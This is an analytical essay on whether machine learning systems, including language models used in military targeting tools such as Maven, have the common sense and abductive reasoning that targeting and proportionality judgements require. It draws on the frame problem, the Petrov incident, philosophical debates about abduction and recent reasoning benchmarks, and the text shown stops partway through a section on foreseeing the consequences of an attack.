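# Common sense, cross-domain reasoning and the limits of machine judgement in targeting

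## Targeting decisions and the argument that machines lack the judgement for them

In targeting, armed forces decide whether to attack, whom or what to attack, and with which weapon. Software now does parts of this work. Some programs pick out vehicles in drone footage, while others rank possible targets and draft plans for the people who decide. Some weapons, once a person has switched them on, find and strike targets without further instruction. A long-standing objection is that this software lacks common sense, the everyday knowledge of how things, people and institutions behave that lets a person notice what matters in a situation nobody described in advance. According to this objection, a program may be better than any soldier at telling a truck from a tractor and still be useless for predicting what happens to the town if the truck blows up.

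When governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, they were mostly talking about future machines. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for targeting and battle management, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and it says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In November governments meeting in Geneva agreed to keep working until 2028 on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, but did not commit to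 binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### One strike, step by step

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) briefly mentions a useful case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks. An army borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers, and somebody attacks the bus after it has returned to purely civilian use. The details that follow are fictional, and the eight steps simplify a sequence that armed forces divide up in their own ways.

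Targeting starts with detection, when a drone's camera picks up a large vehicle moving along a road outside a town. Identification establishes that it is a bus and that it matches one that carried troops to the front two days ago. Verification must then establish whether the bus is a military target now. A bus full of soldiers and a bus full of commuters look much the same from above, so an analyst has to rely on other evidence. It is half past seven on a weekday, the bus is keeping to its old route, it has stopped twice at places where soldiers have no reason to get on, and the army's own trucks came back from repair yesterday.

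If the analyst still thinks there are soldiers aboard, staff next estimate the civilian harm. They count harm to people at the roadside and in the houses, as well as indirect harm, such as what follows if a burning wreck blocks the only bridge to the hospital. They then choose the weapon, the size of the blast and the stretch of road. A commander approves the strike, refuses it, or asks for another hour of watching. If the commander approves, a crew carries out the strike. Afterwards somebody assesses whether the weapon hit, who died, and whether the identification was right.

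Three legal duties govern targeting decisions. Distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm.

The bus is a deliberately hard example. The ICRC contrasts it with missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are military objectives by their nature, and judges the risk of hitting a protected object by mistake to be significantly lower with those. The legal status of a bus depends on how people are using it, so unlike a tank's, it can change within an hour.

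### Where software enters

The usual tool for detection and identification is a narrow learned system, a program trained on data for one kind of task, such as finding vehicles in images. Project Maven began as such a system in 2017. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, and how the Pentagon wanted software to do the searching. Such a system can classify a shape on the road as probably a bus, but it receives no information about timetables or truck repairs and was not designed to use any.

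A decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or assesses targets, or drafts plans, for people who decide, reaches further along the sequence. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, when the software relied on hand-built decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of the many things called military AI. Maven is now the best-known example. It combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy forces, then offers a commander courses of action, which are proposed plans that assign forces and weapons to tasks. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems.

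Part of Maven now runs on language models, systems trained on very large bodies of text, often with images, that can answer questions and draft plans across many subjects. Users can ask it questions in ordinary English. Anthropic's model Claude supplied this ability as of April 2026, though Newsmax reported that the arrangement was ending after a dispute over fully automated strikes and the tracking of US citizens. The journalist Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven draws on more than 179 data feeds and that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once language models were added. These figures do not measure how many of the 5,000 targets were correct.

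Other decision-support systems work quite differently. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of what Israeli intelligence analysts have told reporters, Israel's Lavender gives individual people a risk score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Using changes of address is a problem because civilian families in a bombarded city also move often. Whether the software or its users corrected for this is a question about Lavender in particular. The survey's general point is that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another, so the objection that machines lack common sense should also be assessed separately for each type.

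An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the US Defense Department's wording, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat as the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The definition covers many older weapons, including missiles that home on enemy radar and even landmines. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, adds Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx, defensive systems that a person may oversee but that act faster than a person can. Some autonomous weapons contain a narrow learned system, and others involve no learning.

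With these weapons, approval moves to the front of the eight steps. A person approves a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon then detects, identifies and strikes targets within those limits. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may therefore not know which target it will hit, or when or where. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft from the UN's group of governmental experts, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. If the bus falls within those parameters, no later step requires anyone to check who is on it.

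The meaning of "autonomous" is still disputed, which affects the argument. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a gap in US policy over what the term means. British doctrine of 2017 reserved it for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, which the Ministry of Defence has since replaced, a machine without judgement could not be autonomous, so the argument that autonomous weapons lack judgement would not have applied to any existing weapon.

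### The argument in four steps

Critics seldom set the objection out premise by premise. Put in order, it runs:

1. Sound targeting requires foreseeing consequences beyond what the sensor shows.
2. Foreseeing them requires common sense and cross-domain reasoning.
3. Learned systems lack these, and fail when conditions change.
4. So they should not make targeting judgements.

The bus example shows why people find the opening premise plausible. The camera shows a vehicle, but the case for or against the strike depends on passengers, a bridge and a hospital. The example also illustrates what the next premise adds, cross-domain reasoning, which means using knowledge from one field, such as politics or medicine, to judge a problem in another, such as target identification. The analyst who noticed that the trucks were back from repair was using a fact about vehicle maintenance to decide who was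 on the bus. Nobody had listed truck repairs as a relevant variable, and no list of such variables could have been complete.

Premise (3) makes two claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that learned systems lack the knowledge. The second is that they are brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when conditions change in ways a person would handle easily (engineers call the difference between training data and real use distribution shift). A system could have either fault without the other, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other. A vehicle detector that works in snow, dust and fog is not brittle at detecting vehicles, yet it has no knowledge of hospitals. A language model may write a fluent paragraph about the hospital and then go wrong because somebody worded the question differently.

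The step to (4) is also weaker than it looks. "Targeting judgements" covers everything from spotting a vehicle to approving a strike, and the premises apply to some of these tasks much more than to others. The conclusion also doesn't account for people supplying the judgement beforehand, by confining a weapon to a stretch of open sea or to one kind of radar. The experts' draft relies on this approach. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, without claiming that machines lack common sense, so a state can accept the draft's rule while rejecting premise (3) entirely.

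### Two statements from 2017

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, and Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, did much to shape the modern form of the argument. Both were writing in 2017 about the machines of that time.

Scharre's article for Just Security appeared in the week that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons first met. Machines had by then beaten people at poker and Go, and one had reached a superhuman standard at Go after three days of playing against itself. Scharre argued that little followed from these successes. He wrote that machine learning worked where somebody could specify the task clearly and supply enough data, but that the resulting systems did not understand the context around their task. Outside the bounds of its programming, such a machine could go "from super-smart to super-dumb in an instant", making errors that seemed to show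 a lack of common sense. He added that machines could not exercise judgement, which he defined as weighing contextual factors and competing values.

Scharre's two conditions for success separate the steps of the bus strike fairly well. Finding vehicles in video meets both, because the task is clear and there is plenty of data. Deciding whether a particular bus is a military target on a particular morning does not seem to meet them, since it is hard to say what a training set for that decision would contain.

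Scharre also gave a technical reason for the narrowness of AI systems. Systems of the time struggled to transfer what they had learned from one task to another, and training on a new task tended to erase what they had learned on the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. He wrote that researchers might overcome these limits fairly soon, or that the limits might persist indefinitely. He thought the real difficulty for policymakers was the pace of progress, because a sensible rule for current machines might not suit the next ones.

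Cummings (2017) reached a similar assessment through psychology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, her paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, extended a scheme by Jens Rasmussen that sorts human behaviour by the kind of reasoning behind it. Skill-based behaviour is trained reflex, such as holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, as when a fire light comes on and the pilot steadies the aircraft and turns to the manual. Knowledge-based reasoning begins when the rules do not fit the situation. Her example is the airliner that lost both engines over New York in 2009, whose captain had to picture how a glide to an airport would end, compare it with a landing on the Hudson River, and choose the river. Expertise, the highest level, adds quick, intuitive assessment under the greatest uncertainty.

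Automation gets harder as uncertainty rises through these levels. A control loop can fly an aircraft if it has good sensors, and rules are good candidates for code. Beyond that point, Cummings argued, an algorithm may not be able to tell which rules apply. She held that data-driven algorithms are "inherently brittle" because they cannot generalise and can consider only the measurable variables that designers identified early on.

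Applying the scheme to weapons, she judged that a drone could plausibly hit a static target on a military installation with a high probability of success. Many countries already had missiles that did so. She also asked whether a drone could confirm from live imagery that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill only that person, and wrote, "Currently, the answer to this question is no." She thought that letting a system decide whether a specific target met the criteria for weapons release was "still several years away".

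There is some tension in Cummings's argument between the claim that brittleness is inherent in algorithms that learn from data and the suggestion that a few more years might cure it. Her evidence better fits the milder reading, that brittleness was a limitation of the algorithms of the day. She cited a 2012 paper reporting image recognition at 15.8 per cent accuracy over some 22,000 categories of object, and a 2014 paper reporting 60 to 70 per cent over 1,000 categories. These figures are too old to support a claim about systems in 2026. Cummings did not conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons outright. She doubted that a ban would be practical, given how much of the technology was commercial, and asked that any prohibition be carefully scoped.

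So both authors gave strong support to premise (3) as it stood in 2017, but neither derived a permanent rule from it. Later critics who cite them for a permanent rule have to make their own argument that it is permanent.

### The replies

One reply is that premise (1) is false for some tasks, such as shooting down an incoming rocket or homing on a military radar, which do not need such judgement. Another is that premise (3) no longer holds, because newer models are not narrow and can discuss bus timetables, bridges and hospital access in a single exchange. The last accepts all the premises but not the conclusion, because people also err, and a machine with poor judgement might still do less harm than the frightened or exhausted soldier it replaces. Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command was already making that case for robots in 2005, and *Warfare* reprints his words: "They don't get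 hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

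## What common sense and cross-domain reasoning are, and whether learning from data can supply them

Whether premise (3) still holds for newer models depends on what a machine would need to have common sense. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that people would improve by telling it facts in a formal language instead of rewriting its code. By his standard, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given facts about desks, cars and driving, the program should deduce that he ought to walk to his car and drive there.

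The example leaves out most of the difficulty because McCarthy had already chosen the relevant facts. The program did not have to check whether the car had fuel or whether a flood had closed the road. It also did not have to filter out thousands of facts about desks that are irrelevant to reaching an airport.

### Why a list of relevant facts fails

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into part of this difficulty in 1969. They were trying to prove formally that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, and they needed an extra rule saying that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. This was the frame problem, the need to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. With *m* facts that can change and *n* kinds of action, a programmer may need up to *m* × *n* such rules. A modest model with 1,000 facts and 100 actions could need 100,000.

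The obvious fix is to assume by default that everything stays as it was unless the program knows of an action that changes it. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how easily this goes wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. By default the gun stays loaded and the man stays alive, but firing a loaded gun would kill him, so both defaults cannot hold. The logic of the time could not rule out that the gun had become unloaded during the wait. Later systems handle the example. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), which reviews this history, credits Murray Shanahan with applying formal solutions from mathematical logic.

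The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the bookkeeping was a small part of a bigger problem. *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but it has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the implications of whatever it plans to do. The bomb explodes just as this robot finishes proving that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it stands outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off.

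Sorting facts one at a time into relevant and irrelevant requires thinking about every one of them. People somehow skip most of this sorting. The analyst watching the bus, for example, never considered whether the colour of the depot roof was relevant.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, explained why the sorting has no natural stopping point. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he observed that when people decide what to believe, the evidence can come from anything they know, so botany might bear on astronomy if somebody found the connection. Cross-domain reasoning in targeting is just as open-ended. Adding "truck repairs" to a list of variables would not cover the next case, where the explanation for a bus is a football match.

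Rules have a related weakness, known as the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list all the conditions under which a rule holds. McCarthy's example was a rowing boat, which will carry people across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and so on indefinitely. Similarly, "If the army's trucks are back, soldiers will not be travelling by bus" is a sensible rule, but it fails if the trucks have no fuel or if the army has noticed that somebody is watching them.

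One proposal is to let the machine learn what matters instead of writing lists for it. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) argues that systems which act in a physical or abstract environment can learn from feedback which factors matter, and can learn the preconditions of actions by trial and error. Children presumably learn this way, so the idea is reasonable, but it transfers badly to targeting. No army can strike a thousand buses to find out which ones held soldiers, and after a real strike the attacker may never learn who was aboard. A simulator can supply the trials, but its buses, trucks and timetables behave only as its designers imagined, so the designers must still list what matters in advance.

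Language models learn from text, so nobody has to write the rules down. This removes much of the problem that McCarthy and Hayes had, but it does not show that a model will bring up the right fact when nobody has asked about it, which was Dennett's problem.

### Accuracy, expertise and moral judgement

Common sense is easy to confuse with other properties of a targeting system, such as accuracy, which is the share of cases in a stated set that the system gets right. A detector that correctly labels 99 buses in 100 is accurate, but that figure doesn't measure whether it would notice anything odd about the hundredth. A bus conductor might be unable to read infrared images and still know who rides at half past seven on a weekday.

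Expertise, the top level of Cummings's scheme, is trained knowledge of a field. Much common sense is knowledge that no one trains for, and experts can lack it outside their field and sometimes within it. Good targeting usually needs both, such as an image analyst's ability to recognize a troop carrier and the ability of someone who has lived in a town to recognize a funeral there.

Moral judgement is distinct from common sense. A system might correctly predict that a strike will kill twelve civilians, but whether those deaths are excessive in relation to the military advantage is a further question that no amount of everyday knowledge can settle. Even a complete solution to the common-sense problem would therefore leave some objections to machine targeting standing. Critics who think that only people may make such decisions could accept that machines are very intelligent and still object.

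### Five missiles

The most often cited example of human common sense in a military setting comes from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, as Arab News recounts, the Soviet early warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the Serpukhov-15 bunker, broke protocol by declining to report the strike as confirmed. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

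Probability theory can represent his reasoning quite compactly. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, and Bayes' rule gives the way to update them:

new odds of attack = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody recorded real ones. Suppose the odds of an American attack on an ordinary night are 1 to 100,000, and the system would raise an alarm with probability 0.9 if there were an attack and 0.001 if there were none. The alarm is then 900 times as likely under attack, so it raises the odds to 900 ÷ 100,000, or about 1 to 111. Those odds are frightening when the event is a nuclear war.

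Petrov then considered the number five. Suppose that, given an alarm, a report of only five missiles has a probability of 0.01 if the attack is real and 0.5 if the alarm is false. The report is 50 times more likely if the alarm is false, so the odds of a real attack fall from 0.009 to 0.00018, or about 1 to 5,600. This is still eighteen times the starting odds. An officer reasoning this way should be more worried than at the start of his shift but still conclude that the alarm is almost certainly false.

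The sensor could supply the number five but not the factor of 50, which rests on knowledge of nuclear strategy. Five missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate in full, so an attacker who meant to start a war would have little reason to send so few. For a system designed only to detect launches, five detections are if anything better evidence than one. The same two steps give different results with different starting odds, which also depend on political knowledge.

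| Illustrative odds before the alarm | Odds after the alarm | Odds after the count of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.00018 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 1 to 100 | 9 | 0.18 |

The bottom row might suit an officer who thought war was close. Its final odds correspond to a probability of about 15 per cent. Petrov's argument still works there, but most people would still find that probability worrying.

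Once somebody had thought of treating small salvoes as suspect, a programmer could have given Oko that rule in a line of code. But the calculation behind the rule compares only a deliberate first strike with a false alarm. It leaves out an accidental or unauthorised launch, in which five real missiles would be quite likely. Bayes' rule can weigh only the hypotheses that somebody has thought to include.

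The story has also survived because Petrov was right. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, radar operators reported a large flight of aircraft approaching Hawaii. The officer who took the call, Kermit Tyler, knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. He too explained an alarm by using knowledge that the radar did not have, and he explained away a real attack. One success is therefore poor evidence for how reliable this kind of reasoning is. It does show what the reasoning consists of, and why a better launch detector would not have supplied it. (Whether an officer like Petrov is a good model for human oversight of machines is a separate matter.)

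### Hunter and Bowen's argument from logic

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of international relations, think machine learning is the wrong kind of method for doing what Petrov did. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), they base their argument on a distinction between forms of inference that goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

Deduction applies a general rule to a case. For example, every bus on this route stops at the market and this bus is on the route, so it stops at the market. Induction goes from observed cases to others like them. The last forty buses at this hour carried commuters, so the next one will too. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best accounts for incomplete evidence. This bus stopped twice at places where soldiers have no reason to get on. That would be unsurprising if it were carrying commuters,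 so it probably is.

They then argue that decisions in war require abduction, that machine learning, which they equate with "narrow AI", relies on induction, and that neither form of inference can substitute for the other. They conclude that more data or computing power cannot fix AI's limited usefulness in command, whether tactical or strategic. If the argument is sound, it applies to every future system that learns from data, however large, which makes it far stronger than anything Scharre or Cummings claimed in 2017.

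It also extends to targeting. The conflict podcast Angry Planet interviewed the two for its episode *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, and the episode's list of topics includes "Targeting things is a command decision". The list also includes the "very real military uses of AI", so they think the technology has some use to armies.

The argument is appealing partly because it applies so well to surprise. An enemy tries to do what the record does not lead anyone to expect, and a system that extends past patterns will perform worst when the enemy succeeds. More records of ordinary days would not help much. *Awareness*, a paper from outside the military debate, similarly contrasts abduction with collecting masses of data for statistics and algorithms to analyse. It describes abduction as reasoning from a small set of specific and significant data, as doctors do in diagnosis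 and detectives do with a crime.

In a note to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues about the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and war is presumably no simpler than that game. The proof shows that players can arrange the cards so that the game carries out the steps of any computer program. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever stop, so none can always tell who will win the game.

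But people play *Magic* well, and a machine could too, because playing well does not require a method that is correct for every possible arrangement of cards. Undecidability limits every algorithm, so anyone who claims that it gives human commanders an advantage would have to show that commanders can do what no algorithm can. Petrov's inference is not evidence of that, because it can be written in two lines of arithmetic.

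### Whether abduction is separate from probability

Petrov's reasoning is a problem for the claim that abduction and induction are not interchangeable. He inferred the best explanation of the evidence, which is abduction, but his reasoning also fits Bayes' rule, because he moved from a less probable explanation to a more probable one as a statistician would recommend.

The word "abduction" covers at least two activities. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) distinguishes weak abduction (generating a hypothesis without much commitment to it) from strong abduction (choosing the best or most probable hypothesis among rivals). Strong abduction is close to what the philosopher Gilbert Harman named "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. If the best explanation is the one most likely to be true, then choosing it means comparing probabilities, which a program can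 do in principle.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether explanation should add anything once the probabilities are known. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that it should not. If someone raises the probability of a hypothesis beyond what Bayes' rule allows because it explains well, they will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. He also pointed out that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Peter Lipton answered that explanatory reasoning and Bayes' rule can be used together, because people rarely know the probabilities the rule requires and use explanatory considerations to estimate them. Petrov asked what a five-missile attack would be for, rather than looking up its probability.

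On Lipton's view, abduction involves real work, most of it done before the arithmetic, but it is not a rival logic. This leaves Hunter and Bowen with the narrower claim, which still has some force, that machine learning may be fine at weighing hypotheses but bad at coming up with them. For example, somebody had to come up with the hypothesis of an accidental launch, which the calculation left out.

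*Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2022) disputes even that narrower claim, arguing that machine learning is abduction. On this account, induction starts from a known property of some objects and extends it to the whole class. A learning program starts with observations and no hypothesis, and has to find the pattern that unites them, which is what Peirce meant by abduction. This is a fair but limited description of training. A vehicle detector searches for a pattern only among functions from images to labels, a space its designers fixed beforehand, so it could never arrive at the explanation "the trucks are back from repair". The paper therefore shows that the label "inductive" is less secure than Hunter and Bowen assume, but it does little to show whether such programs can find the explanations that targeting needs.

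People may not be natural abductive reasoners either. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on diagnosis (inferring causes from effects) that gives some reason to think a deductive scheme comes more naturally to people than an abductive one. The contrast between commanders who reason abductively and machines that reason inductively oversimplifies both.

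*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, uses the same vocabulary but reaches the opposite practical conclusion, that AI systems are "particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning". In Pfaff's example, armoured vehicles are spread across a valley too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack, and a model flags the formation as unusual. Soldiers suggest that it might be a feint or might be shielding something valuable, such as air defences. They adjust the model to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. The model also checks the anomaly against earlier reports and updates its assessment as evidence comes in.

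In this example, the soldiers supply the hypotheses and the model does the searching and updating, though Pfaff says elsewhere that some systems can generate candidate explanations. The valley example is hypothetical, so it illustrates a plausible division of labour but is not evidence that the division works.

Pfaff also borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer that more data and processing power can help to find. A mystery involves such things as enemy intent and deception, and more data does not automatically resolve it. Pfaff leaves mysteries to commanders. This is fairly close to Hunter and Bowen's conclusion about command, but he reaches it without claiming that machines are incapable of one kind of logic. His reason is also easier to test. An operator can check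 the sensor data to see whether the model identified a tank correctly, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available.

### What training settles

Even if training a language model is purely induction, the trained model may be capable of more than induction. Natural selection does not reason, yet it produced humans, who can work out why an engine will not start. A model will better predict the next word of a mechanic's report if it represents which faults cause which symptoms. Training might produce such a representation, or it might produce a simpler substitute based on which words tend to occur together. We cannot tell which from the training method alone, so finding out requires testing the model.

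Hunter and Bowen could reply that they were writing about narrow systems. In a note, they dismiss "general" AI as science fiction and cite the computer scientist Erik Larson for the claim that no known research programme could lead to it. But their abstract equates narrow AI with machine learning in general, which includes language models. Either these models count as narrow, and a narrow system is not necessarily limited to a single task, or they do not, and the argument does not cover them. The journal received the paper in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which helps explain why its categories fit today's systems poorly.

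An older argument holds that no amount of testing could help. An article in Military Strategy Magazine warns strategists that they assume, usually without saying so, that artificial intelligence is possible at all. It presents the case against that assumption made by the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop in 2021, which relies on John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook and follows it to return sensible written answers to questions in Chinese. He understands none of it, and Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position. Bishop concludes that computation can never produce understanding, and that without understanding, AI will never be able to carry knowledge smoothly from one domain to another. He expects AI systems to improve but always to remain liable to egregious mistakes.

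The last step does not follow from the Chinese Room. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If his argument succeeds, it shows that a system can perform perfectly without understanding anything, so it cannot also show that a lack of understanding must cause mistakes. Bishop needs another reason to expect them. The magazine's author takes no position on Bishop's argument and notes that philosophers have divided bitterly over Searle's. A commander who wants to know whether a system will notice the signs that a bus is full of commuters does not need to settle the dispute about understanding. The dispute may matter more to people who think a decision to kill requires someone who understands what killing is, but they are making the moral objection.

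### How well language models find explanations

In *Is AI already killing people by accident?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that generative AI still has problems with common sense, and serious problems with reasoning and interpreting images. He was responding to a strike on a school in Iran, and said he had no idea whether AI had played any part in it. To support the point about common sense, he pointed to an "endless stream of examples", including one then circulating on X.

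Examples like these prove that failures still happen, but they are poor evidence of how often, because people share absurd answers more than sensible ones. Even a low failure rate may be little comfort if the failures are egregious and the output is a target. Marcus calls for empirical studies of civilian harm, because he says that without them nobody will know whether AI is helping or hurting. He expects the answer to differ from task to task, with worse results in unfamiliar situations.

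General reasoning has been measured, but the results depend heavily on what the test asks for. The easiest format gives the model two observations and two candidate explanations. For example, a man leaves his bicycle outside a shop and then walks home, and the model must choose whether somebody stole the bicycle or he bought a newspaper. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used items like this to compare 120 people with reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The items came from a dataset published in 2020 by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues. They had people edit a correct explanation as little as possible until it became wrong, then used an older language model, BERT, to keep the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. The 2026 study recorded how long people took and how often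 they were right, and its main finding is that effort aligns between people and models.

That is some evidence against the idea that machine learning and abduction are unrelated. But according to the same paper, most earlier work found that people consistently outperformed models. The test items have also been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them. The test also supplies the two explanations, so the model does only the strong part of abduction, choosing between them, and not the weak part, generating them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of the field, separates generating hypotheses from selecting them and says that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage". It calls for tests that change as they proceed and that connect explanations to their consequences.

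Tests of the frame problem call for similar caution. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* presents the problem as a prompt in ordinary language. This makes it testable, but the person writing the prompt has to choose what to include, and a short description of a room leaves out most of what the robot in Dennett's story would have had to ignore. The story is also so famous that it may have appeared many times in a model's training data.

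Longer chains of action are more revealing. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a language model works through a series of actions and updates its description of the situation as it goes. The researchers sorted the wrong answers from this method and from the ordinary prompting they compared it with. They found that models lost track of things an action had left unchanged, missed indirect effects, and overlooked preconditions. The best model in the study, DeepSeek-V3, dates from the end of 2024, so these errors may well have become less frequent since. But they are the types of error that McCarthy and his successors would have predicted, even though nobody had written the models a list of rules that could be incomplete.

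The most useful results for targeting come from Salimi (2026), in *AbductionBench*, which brings many separate tests into one framework and sorts them by how the evidence arrives. In static tasks the model sees everything at once. In passive tasks the evidence comes in stages, and in interactive tasks the model has to ask for it. Writing out the reasoning did not help every model on every task, and within a dataset the longer chains of reasoning went with lower accuracy. (Perhaps the harder questions produce both the long chains and the mistakes, so this is no proof that thinking longer does damage.)

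When evidence arrived in stages, the models rarely revised their initial hypothesis. This weakness is worrying because an officer who could not revise his first judgement in 1983 would have accepted the alarm without considering that it reported only five missiles. In targeting, the only purpose of the extra hour spent watching a bus is to let somebody change their mind. A model that labelled the bus a troop transport at the start of the hour and did not revise that label would make the hour worthless, even if it scored well when given the full record at once.

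The interactive tasks come closest to Dennett's problem, because the model has to decide what to find out. Salimi found that a relevant opening question was associated with a correct final answer, and that the share of relevant actions declined as the tasks went on. None of the tasks required a model to notice, unprompted and while doing something else, that a repair schedule had become evidence about who was on a bus.

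## Foreseeing the consequences of an attack

Premise (1), that sound targeting requires foreseeing consequences beyond what the sensor shows, concerns what happens after the bomb lands, whereas working out who is on a bus concerns the present. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to foresee less than critics of military AI sometimes assume, but still much more than the sensor shows.

### What the treaty requires

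Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the proportionality rule twice. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 turns the prohibition into duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and they must not launch the attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Attackers must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

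In the proportionality rule, "expected" refers to what the attacker could foresee when deciding, so hindsight does not count. A commander who checks carefully does not break the rule by killing a family that no available intelligence had placed in the building. Attacking for a trivial gain while expecting thirty civilian deaths does break it, even if the bomb fails to explode. "Anticipated" applies the same test to the military advantage, and "concrete and direct" excludes vague hopes, such as generally shortening the war.

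There is no formula for how much civilian harm is "excessive", and no common unit for comparing twelve lives with a radar. The limit rises with the military advantage, so an attack that causes heavy civilian losses can be lawful, while one that kills a single civilian for a slight advantage can be unlawful.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, the generally accepted test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. The US Department of Defense refers to commanders' "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time". An honest but careless officer would pass a test of good faith alone but could fail the reasonable commander test, which is an objective standard.

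### Which consequences count

An attack can have direct, indirect and strategic effects. The weapon causes direct harm through blast, fragments and falling masonry. Indirect harm, which lawyers often call reverberating effects, occurs when people lose something they depend on, such as power, clean water or medical care. Strategic effects include escalation by the enemy and loss of support among the local population.

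Direct harm to civilians plainly counts in a proportionality assessment. Lawyers increasingly agree that indirect harm counts too if the attacker could reasonably foresee it, but they have not settled how far along the chain of causes an attacker must look. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a Chatham House report, examines the civilian-harm side of the rule, and Just Security lists causation and foreseeability among the criteria the report addresses.

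The wording of Article 51 gives some support to a broad reading, because "direct" describes the military advantage but not the civilian harm. The drafters could have used the same word to exclude indirect harm.

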